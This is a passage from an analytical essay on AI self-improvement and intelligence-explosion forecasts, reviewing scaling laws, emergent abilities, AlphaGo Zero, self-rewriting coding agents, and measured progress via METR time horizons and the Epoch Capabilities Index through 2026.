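Retraining doesn't prevent the explosion in these models, but it makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long. Forethought's central guess is that the pace of progress doubles after about five doublings of efficiency, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.2. It expects retraining to matter less if automation comes gradually, because companies would have shortened their training runs beforehand. In that case, the pace would double after about six doublings of efficiency instead of five, because one of the six would go toward faster training.

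Under the basic equation, if the exponent is 1.2 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes 30 days, efficiency reaches infinity on day 232. Each doubling takes more than a day until about day 225, when software is already 33 million times as efficient as at the beginning. The model is least believable in the final week, because the equation has no minimum cycle time. The same is true of Forethought's spreadsheets, in which retraining is continuous. By Ord's theorem, any minimum cycle time would remove the infinity from all of these results.

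Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden avoided infinities by including a ceiling in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They ran their model many times with randomly drawn values for three uncertain quantities:

- the initial speedup of software progress when AI replaces human researchers, between 2-fold and 32-fold
- the returns to research, between 0.4 and 3.6
- the room for improvement before software reaches its limits, between a factor of 10^6 and a factor of 10^16

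Davidson and Houlden held computing power fixed, so all the gains came from software. They estimated a 60 percent chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent rate, counting gains from both chips and software. They acknowledge that guesswork shaped the results. The ranges of input values are so wide that the percentages mostly reflect their judgment about which values are plausible.

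In recent years, effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress is a thousandfold gain. To fit that gain into one year, effective compute would have to double about every five weeks, or every 11 days to fit in ten years of progress.

A tenfold speedup has the same effect on time horizons. They double every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, by METR's latest figure. Research that went ten times as fast would cut the doubling time to 11 days, so the horizon would grow by 6.5 percent a day instead of 0.6 percent. For the horizon to double every day, AI would have to speed up progress about 110-fold.

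## Experiments on scaling and on programs that improve themselves

Every mathematical model of self-improvement rests on an assumption about how much capability an extra unit of effort adds. Researchers can test parts of that assumption by varying the computing power, the training data or the number of improvement cycles and measuring the results. In most of these experiments, performance improves smoothly, but each further gain takes more resources than the last. Exceptions include a Go program that gained thousands of rating points in a day and a half by playing against itself.

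### What ten times the computing power buys

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Its prediction error, called the loss, is low if it gave high probabilities to the tokens that came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss falls as training gets bigger. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss depended far more on a network's size than on its shape. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

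For a budget of computing power C, spent in the best way, they found

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^–0.050, or 0.89, a cut of 11 percent. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any increase on a larger model. With ten times the computing power, they would have made the model 5.4 times as large and used only 1.9 times as much data.

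Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues overturned that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and found that size and data should grow at the same rate. To test this, they built Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters. It used the same computing power as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion, but four times as much data, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. They also fitted a formula that treats size and data separately:

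L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain even if both were unlimited, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The published constants were wrong because the original team had rounded its figures and its fitting program had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 data points from one of the original graphs and got a much better fit with E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366.

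With the corrected constants, a model of Chinchilla's size trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a loss of 1.974, which is 0.157 above the floor. Ten times the computing power is enough to train a model with about 3.2 times the parameters on 3.2 times the data. The excess over the floor then falls by a third, to 0.104, but the total loss falls by less than 3 percent. A loss of 1.974 is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among 7.2 equally likely tokens. For the bigger model the number is 6.8, and at the floor it would still be 6.2. Halving the excess takes about 50 times the computing power.

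These curves are very predictable. In 2026 the open research project Marin registered a forecast for its largest training run in advance, based on runs that used a three-hundredth of the computing power. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, a page about one of the smaller models, reports that the forecast was within 0.2 percent of the final loss. If a machine improved only by adding computing power to a fixed method, its builders could work out beforehand how its prediction error would fall. But the formula doesn't show what the model can do at each level of loss, and it assumes that the method stays the same.

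### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Developers now put much more computing power than before into reinforcement learning. A model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a scaling law for this stage, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip). They measured the share of 1,000 mathematics problems, held back from training, that a model solved. Since that share can't exceed 100 percent, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

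R = R₀ + (A – R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computing power that produces half of the possible gain, and B is the steepness. If B is 1, a model at the halfway point needs ten times the computing power to reach 91 percent of the gain and a hundred times to reach 99 percent. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, and the second half followed their prediction closely.

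Different training methods had different ceilings. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Most of the other popular adjustments only made the model approach the same ceiling sooner, and some methods that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones. Even an accurate extrapolation of the old method's curve would have underestimated what the model could reach. This matters for self-improvement because an AI researcher would be looking for changes that raise the ceiling.

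Users can also get better answers after training by letting a model reason for longer. *Exstill* (2026) cites figures from the Chinese company DeepSeek for its V4.1-Flash model. Raising the model's effort setting from 25 to 100 lifted its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1 to 76.3 percent, while using about 2.5 times as many tokens. Changing the setting takes almost no time, so dividing the gain by the elapsed time would give an absurdly high growth rate. But the gain doesn't accumulate, because each new question needs the extra reasoning again. Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) associates it with models abandoning answers that were already correct.

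### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The loss falls smoothly as models grow, but test scores sometimes rise abruptly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. In arithmetic, for example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit additions right, and then the score climbed steeply at about 13 billion parameters. If useful abilities can appear this way, a slightly larger model might have a dangerous one that its predecessor showed no sign of.

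Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the researchers' choice of metric creates the jump. Many of the tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, and its errors are independent. If its accuracy on each step is p, its chance of success is p^20.

| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 85% | 3.9% |
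| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Accuracy per step rises from 80 to 95 percent in three equal stages. The first stage adds less than 3 percentage points to the success rate on whole tasks, and the third adds 24. Someone who tested the model only on whole tasks would see almost no improvement and then a sharp rise, though its accuracy per step had improved evenly.

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) provides a real case, a test of 19 models on a Korean reasoning benchmark. Models trained with fewer than about 2 × 10^25 operations scored near zero, and scores rose sharply above that level. The researchers then fitted a trend to the weaker models' results on each step. It predicted how the stronger models would do on every step except the last, a simple division. Because the ability to divide is unlikely to emerge so late, the researchers suspect that errors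 had built up over the earlier steps.

Schaeffer and colleagues also produced the effect on purpose in an image model. Nobody had reported emergent abilities in image models, and researchers working on them didn't use such harsh metrics. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, an ability appeared to emerge when Schaeffer scored the model with a harsh metric.

This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter. A person who needs all 20 steps done correctly gets little from a system that gets each step right 85 percent of the time, and a lot from one that does so 99 percent of the time. Developers can often predict such a jump by measuring performance on the individual steps. Marin does this routinely. Below a certain scale, its models' accuracy stays near chance, while the probabilities they give to correct answers rise smoothly.

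Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), found that certain abilities jump once the loss falls to a tipping point, even when measured with continuous metrics. Zhao, Qin and colleagues give the best explanation so far in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). Developers usually train one model of each size, but Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small ones, differing only in the random numbers that set their starting state and the order of their data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters. Some models had learned a method that worked for longer numbers, and the others had not.

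The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. But a researcher who trained only one model of each size might get a failure at one size and a success at the next, and report a sudden breakthrough. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of error, so the jump is real for an individual model even though its probability changes smoothly with size. The one abrupt change was at a minimum size, below which no model ever found the method.

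They saw the same pattern in language models, though in a rather artificial setting. They erased part of a 500-million-parameter model and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. The scores again fell into two clusters, one close to zero and the other at or above 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. Most of that jump came from learning to answer in the required format.

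### AlphaGo Zero

The clearest case of very fast measured growth is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2017. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had studied human games. AlphaGo Zero began with the rules and random moves, and it improved in a loop:

1. Before each move, the program explores possible continuations 1,600 times. A neural network guides it by guessing which moves are good and who is likely to win.
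2. This search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its guesses match the moves the search chose and the actual winner of the game.
4. The better network guides later searches, which find better moves still.

DeepMind tracked AlphaGo Zero's progress in Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. The program started from random play, rated below –3,000 on the published graph. After 36 hours it passed AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which was rated 3,739. It had therefore gained at least 6,700 points, or more than 180 an hour. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none.

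A second run with a larger network lasted 40 days.

| Training time | Level reached | Rating | Average gain per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Random moves | Below –3,000 | |
| 3 days | AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | More than 2,000 |
| 21 days | AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals in 2017 | 4,858 | 62 |
| 40 days | Final version | 5,185 | 17 |

So a machine has improved by thousands of points a day, on a scale with a more definite meaning than IQ. But the early points are partly an artifact. A gap of 6,700 points implies odds of more than 10^16 to one, and nobody could play enough games to check that. The figure is the sum of many smaller gaps between successive versions, and the first versions only had to beat opponents that played almost at random.

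The curve then flattened, even though every improvement fed back into training. AlphaGo Zero's playing strength, as distinct from its Elo rating, nearly tripled every hour during the first day and a half of the short training run. At the end of the long one, it was growing by about 10 percent a day. A better player produced better training games, but the games did not improve enough to keep up the pace, which means the exponent in the basic equation for self-improvement was below 1.

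Several features of Go made the early speed possible. The rules never change and a computer can simulate them perfectly, so the program could practice entirely in simulation. The final position shows who won, so the program got an exact score without a human judge. It always played against a version of itself, so its opponent was always about as good as it was. Games were also quick, and the first run completed 4.9 million of them in 72 hours, or about 19 a second. By contrast, an AI system that designs other AI systems may have to wait hours or months to learn whether an idea worked, and the answer is often ambiguous.

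The loop also changed only the numbers in the network. People had written the search procedure, the learning rule and the network's design, and AlphaGo Zero could not edit any of them. Its skill did not carry over to anything else. To apply a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess and the Japanese game shogi, DeepMind had to train a new network from scratch for each game, using 5,000 specialized chips to generate the practice games.

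### AI systems that rewrite code

In newer experiments, AI systems edit programs, including their own code. The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs are almost never practical, so today's systems make a change, run a test and keep the change if the score goes up.

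*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) applies this method to a coding agent, which is a language model with a scaffold that lets it edit files and run commands. The agent rewrites its scaffold, and the system stores promising versions in an archive so that later versions can branch from any of them. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, used a simpler loop in which an agent repeatedly edited the program that trains a small language model. In the most thorough study, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues built a system called AIDE² at the company Weco AI. It rewrites an agent that does AI research and grades each version on a set of research tasks. *RSI-Env* (2026) reports a shorter case in which an agent changed both its scaffold and its underlying model.

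| System | Starting score | Final score | Cycles | Time | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 20% of software problems solved | 50% | 80 | About 2 weeks | Language model, test, rules for choosing versions |
| Karpathy's agent | 2.02 hours to train a model to GPT-2's level | 1.80 hours | About 700 edits, about 20 kept | About 2 days | The agent itself, the goal |
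| AIDE² | Grade of 0.703 | 0.778 | 99 rewrites, 7 kept | 8 days | Language models, tasks, budgets, the agent proposing the rewrites |
| RSI-Env's agent | 82% on a test of factual questions | 88% | 2 | Not reported | The test |

All four made progress without a person choosing the changes. Karpathy's agent found ways to improve the training of a small model, and they also worked on a model with twice as many layers. But the models it trained were far too weak to replace it, so the agent did not improve itself.

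The same is true of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025 in which Gemini models propose changes to a program and automatic tests select the best. It has no single starting score, because DeepMind applied it to many separate problems. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. As Genewein and colleagues mention, it also improved circuits in production chips. It made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23 percent faster, but this cut the total training time by only 1 percent. DeepMind's engineers still chose the problems and wrote the tests, and AlphaEvolve didn't rewrite the Gemini models it used.

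AIDE² is the best test of whether such gains are real. Each candidate agent had a fixed budget in dollars, so it couldn't win by spending more, and Srikanth and colleagues graded it on data it had never seen. The starting agent always built on its best solution so far and reread its whole history at every step. The final agent switched among five strategies, moved its best solution to a different strategy every five steps, and worked from short summaries. The summaries made its prompts about 50 times shorter on some tasks, which left money for more attempts. But one new rule, meant to avoid solutions that had scored well by luck, never changed which solution the agent chose.

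The improvements also carried over to tasks that had not been used to select them. On four other benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, the final agent matched or beat a commercial agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. The version from the 47th step did better than the final one on two of the four, so the later gains were less general than the earlier ones. Two more runs of the experiment produced only two and four accepted rewrites.

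### Whether the gains compound

Good's argument also requires the improved system to be better at making the next improvement. In AIDE², however, the company's human-designed agent proposed all 99 rewrites, so Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test. The self-improved agent from step 47 proposed the rewrites in three runs, and the human-designed agent proposed them in three others, with 50 steps in each run. The average final grades were 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the human-designed one. The self-improved agent seemed to reach that level sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40, but three runs each were too few to tell, and more would have cost too much.

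Both averages are also very close to the original run's 0.778. That might be a coincidence, or it might mean that agents using this language model can't score much higher on these tasks, however good their scaffolds are.

*SelfSearch* (2026) makes a more direct comparison. In the full system, each revised coding agent makes the next revision. In a second version, the original agent makes every revision, though its edits still accumulate. On a benchmark of software problems, the second version scored 1.7 percentage points lower than the full system with a GPT model and 2.9 points lower with a DeepSeek model. So the improved agents were somewhat better at improving agents, but the effect was small, and in one of the GPT lineages the original agent did slightly better as the reviser.

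Most self-improving systems level off quickly, some after a few rounds, according to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), a review of the field. Models that revise their answers without outside feedback often make them worse. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine depended on a benchmark that people had built. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve.

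In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) went further and wrote that every experiment had produced modest gains for one or two cycles and then stalled. That was too strong even then, because the Darwin Gödel Machine had run for 80 cycles, and AIDE² has since found seven successive improvements. El Louadi makes a better point when he says that people still define the goal, the score and the range of permitted changes. He also argues that smooth scaling laws count against an intelligence explosion, but these laws can't show what happens when AI systems improve the method, because researchers measured them by choosing the amount of computing power themselves and holding the method fixed.

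### Narrow gains and broad ones

Fast gains become rarer as the range of tasks widens. *RecurSciBench* (2026) tested four self-improving agent systems on 20 scientific tasks that they had not practiced on. Across the 24 versions that the systems produced, the overall change from the starting point ranged from a loss of 3.34 percent to a gain of 2.62 percent, and half of the versions got worse. Every version did worse on at least 8 of the 20 tasks. One system improved in all six of its versions and another declined in all six, so the design of the self-improvement loop matters. *RSI-Env* likewise found that gains on the target test could come with losses elsewhere, and *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) cites several studies in which scaffolds tuned on one set of tasks were only partly better on others.

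Training the model itself has the same problem. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. How reliably the early part of a run predicted later performance also varied by subject and training mixture.

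Cheng and colleagues traced part of this to the strategies that the models used. Over repeated attempts at a question, the Qwen model used an average of 3.24 different strategies before training and 2.66 afterward. Using fewer strategies helps when they work but hurts when a task needs one that training has suppressed. The trained model was often more likely to solve a problem on its first try but less likely to solve it at least once in 1,024 tries. One exception was a planning puzzle that the model had rarely solved before training. The model's success rate rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent on the first try and from 34 to 51 percent over 1,024 tries. About one in eight of the trained model's responses also used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model, so training can do more than change how often a model uses its existing strategies.

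Broad tests also tend to hide jumps in single skills. If a hundred skills each appear abruptly, at points spread evenly over a thousandfold increase in computing power, each doubling adds about ten of them and the average score rises almost in a straight line. Results from large collections of models fit this pattern. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis by Sun and Wang of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition. This suggests that broad ability rarely arrives all at once, but it doesn't rule out jumps in individual models, because pooling thousands of different models would blur a jump that came at a different size in each family.

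Controlled experiments therefore give evidence of sudden gains on narrow tasks, especially where a computer can run millions of attempts and score each one exactly. None has produced a comparable gain across a broad range of tasks. But the self-improvement experiments lasted two weeks at most on modest budgets, and they left the underlying language model unchanged or, in RSI-Env's case, trained it on 48 examples. None let an AI system design and train a large successor from scratch, which is the cycle in Good's argument.

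## The measured pace of AI progress since 2019

The longest self-improvement experiment ran for about two weeks, but public test results for AI models go back to 2019. Those results show the pace that self-improvement would have to beat. They can't show how much of the progress came from AI improving itself, because computing power and research staff grew and methods improved over the same years.

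### Time horizons

The time horizon has one of the longest records. METR's first study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR repeated the analysis with more tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days (about 4.3 months) for models released since 2023. The latest estimate, from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is about 3.6 months.

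A doubling time of T days is equivalent to daily growth of 2^(1/T) – 1.

| Estimate | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per day | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 0.35% | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 0.53% | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 0.79% | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | About 110 days | 0.63% | 10-fold |

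The headline doubling times of 196, 131 and 110 days cover different periods and different tasks, so their decline doesn't by itself show a steady acceleration. On METR's older tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131. The January data already gave 89 days for models released since 2024, which is shorter than the November figure. Time horizons clearly began to grow faster around 2024, but it is much less clear that their growth has sped up again since.

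The levels are less certain than the growth rate. These are METR's estimates on the January 2026 tasks, which is why GPT-5's horizon is longer than the 2 hours and 17 minutes of the older estimate:

| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
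| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

GPT-3.5, from 2022, had a horizon of about 30 seconds, according to Lee. By November 2026, the best public models had reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. At the growth rates in the first table, the horizon grew by an average of about one second a day in March 2023 and about ten minutes a day in November 2026.

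All of these figures depend on how long people take to do the same tasks, and Witkin objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative sample of its staff's peers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much errors in the human times matter. METR treats each task's human time as exact, even where it is an estimate. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If the human times were all off by the typical difference between one person and another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

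But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. An error that stretches every task by the same factor raises or lowers the whole curve without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias, which would change the slope. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than measured.

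### The change of pace in 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more kinds of test than the time horizon. Epoch AI estimates that it has risen 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's own version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Both rates are about 0.04 points a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the index, so a machine that gained 300 points in a day would improve by fifteen times that difference. At 14 points a year, the same gain would take 21 years.

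In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematical ability, and an index made from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each:

- a single straight line
- two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
- a straight line that may bend once
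- a line that steepens slowly, with the logarithm of time
- a quadratic curve
- a power law
- an exponential
- a hyperbola

A reasoning model is a model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1 was the first well-known example.

A curve with more adjustable parameters fits old data better, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data not used to fit them. For the time horizon, it fitted each curve to results up to January 2024 and compared the curve's predictions with later models' results. It then added the next model, refitted the curves, and repeated this until the data ran out. The main score was the average prediction error for models released within the following six months.

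The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had all accelerated. Across those three measures, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started at a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best.

The hyperbola is the curve for singular growth. Its formula is

y = a + b / (t₀ – t)

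where t is time and y becomes infinite on the date t₀. It did not come out best, either across the three accelerating measures or on WeirdML. That isn't strong evidence against it, because several of the accelerating curves did well on individual measures, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not pin down a growth rate. A hyperbola with a distant t₀ is almost straight for years, so a few dozen models can't rule one out.

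The best-fitting pair of straight lines shows that the pace changed once, when a new kind of model arrived, and has been steady since. This also isn't an intelligence explosion. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so each straight line on that measure represents ordinary exponential growth.

WeirdML may help explain why the pace changed. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and developers have not aimed their recent training at such conditions. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning well because a computer can check the answers automatically. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

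### The largest jumps

A trend line can hide sudden jumps. One way to measure a jump is to estimate how long the same gain would have taken at the earlier pace.

| Step | Time it took | Gain | Time at the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 (2024) | 7 months | Time horizon from 5 or 9 minutes to 40 | 14 to 19 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 (2025–26) | 2.5 months | Time horizon from 5.3 to 12 hours | 5 months |
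| Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 2 months | About 8 points on Anthropic's version of the ECI | 6 to 9 months |

In the first row, GPT-4o's time horizon is 9 minutes on METR's older tasks and 5 minutes on the newer ones. The o1 in that row is the full version from December 2024, and the earlier pace is a doubling every 196 days. The second row uses a doubling every 131 days. Its gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is well within the margin of error, since the interval for Opus 4.6 starts at the estimate for Opus 4.5.

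New methods clearly contributed to the jump in 2024, because reasoning models were trained and used in a new way. But the effect of these methods is hard to separate from the effect of more computing power. Epoch AI notes that within the same few months, developers began to use more reinforcement learning, spend more computing power on each answer, and have models write out their reasoning.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, broke the trend in Anthropic's internal scores. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, estimates the new pace from two starting points. If the trend bends at Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times as fast. If it bends one model later, at Opus 4.6, the pace rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or more than four times as fast. By the second estimate, two months of work produced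 as much progress as 8.6 months at the earlier pace. Reading the scores off Anthropic's graph gives a gain of about 8 points, equal to six months at the earlier pace. The estimate of the new pace more than doubles when the starting point moves by one model, so it is not a reliable basis for a forecast.

Whether Mythos Preview was a jump for AI as a whole depends on what it is compared with. Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put it on the existing trend of Epoch AI's index. Those estimates convert the same Anthropic scores so that models from OpenAI and Google can be included. Anthropic had been behind on the index, so part of the jump was Anthropic catching up with other companies. The converted score of about 161 was probably a little too high, because Anthropic set its scale by giving 130 points to the newer version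 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI had used the original.

Time horizons give a partial check. Todd expected Mythos Preview to have a 50 percent horizon of about 40 hours, while Forecasting AI Futures expected 87. They disagreed about how many index points correspond to a doubling of the horizon, and METR's tasks couldn't settle it because the longest took people about 30 hours. The 80 percent horizon is shorter and easier to measure. It was about one hour for Opus 4.6, and Todd said six hours for Mythos Preview would confirm six months of progress in two months. Ramez Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that METR's chart put it at 4 hours. That is below Todd's threshold, but 80 percent horizons had been doubling every three to four months, so the two doublings from one hour to four still represent six to eight months of progress in two months.

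Computing power is probably part of the explanation. Mythos Preview cost users about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. Anthropic may have made an unusually big increase in computing power that it couldn't keep repeating. But by one outside guess, training used about 10^27 operations, which is roughly what the long-term trend predicts. Anthropic credited advances by its human researchers. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that AI had not helped them significantly, but it kept the details secret.

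METR estimated in November 2026 that, with unreleased models included, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. From public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that the rate of progress hadn't changed, because Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, scored back on the old trend line. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this argument fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

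Forecasting AI Futures also calculated that if the time horizon kept doubling every month, as it had in those two months, then by the end of 2026 AI systems would complete tasks that take a person more than five years. The blog called this unlikely, and the 27 hours measured in November is far shorter, even allowing for the harder tasks. For comparison with the fictional machine, the fastest two months in the public record brought a gain of 8 points in 61 days, or 0.13 points a day. At that rate, a gain of 300 points would take more than six years.

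### Real work inside AI companies

In November 2026 Naam argued that the curves are misleading however well researchers measure them. In the company records he analyzed, the 80 percent horizon was 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while benchmark scores would suggest roughly six to nine hours. He also argued that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend or *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of very rapid AI progress, would predict.

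OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company got its public figures. An AI system read the records of researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was unclear. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

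The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, gives success rates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Length of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula can turn these four percentages into rough time horizons if the tasks in each row are treated as having a length in the middle of the range. The 50 percent horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. The 80 percent horizon barely changed, from 13 minutes to 16, because success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success against task length. The 80 percent figures are less reliable because they are extrapolated to tasks far shorter than any in the table. Still, the estimates suggest that Naam's slow growth is real at a success rate of 80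 percent and largely disappears at 50.

The OpenAI data do not show that progress in real work has stalled. A doubling time of five months is longer than METR's 3.6 months but shorter than the seven months in METR's first study. Google published a chart for only one period, when it released its Gemini Argon model, so its data can't show growth.

The difference in level is harder to explain away, though part of it comes from how task length is measured. METR timed people who were new to the project, and Naam acknowledges that someone who knew the field well might need only a tenth as long. If the companies' estimates assume an expert's speed, a gap of 33 or 41 times shrinks to three or four times, or about two doublings. The mix of tasks may also have changed. OpenAI warns that researchers may hand over different work as the agents improve, and if that work is harder, success rates will rise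 more slowly than ability.

Even the full gap, a factor of 33, would close quickly under exponential growth. Five doublings would cover it, which would take a year and a half at METR's latest pace or just over two years at the pace of OpenAI's 50 percent horizon. Naam accepts this arithmetic, so his case depends heavily on his claim that the 80 percent horizon is growing slowly. His evidence is stronger at high reliability, which a company needs if it wants to leave agents unsupervised.

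Success rates also varied widely by kind of work, which the averages don't show. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79 percent of cases when monitoring training runs and 72 percent when answering technical questions. They succeeded in 35 percent when launching training runs, 29 percent when building environments for training and testing models, and 25 percent when writing the code that runs finished models. Several of the tasks with low success rates are essential to building a successor.

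Other tests from November 2026 support the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Training on automatically checked answers does little to improve performance on work like this, where success is hard to define or takes months to confirm.

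Revenue is a cruder measure of real usefulness, but it is hard to inflate because customers have to pay. According to Todd, revenue at the leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Some of this growth could come from higher prices or from customers overpaying for a new technology, but growth this large would be surprising if the benchmark gains had no practical value.

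### How forecasters did

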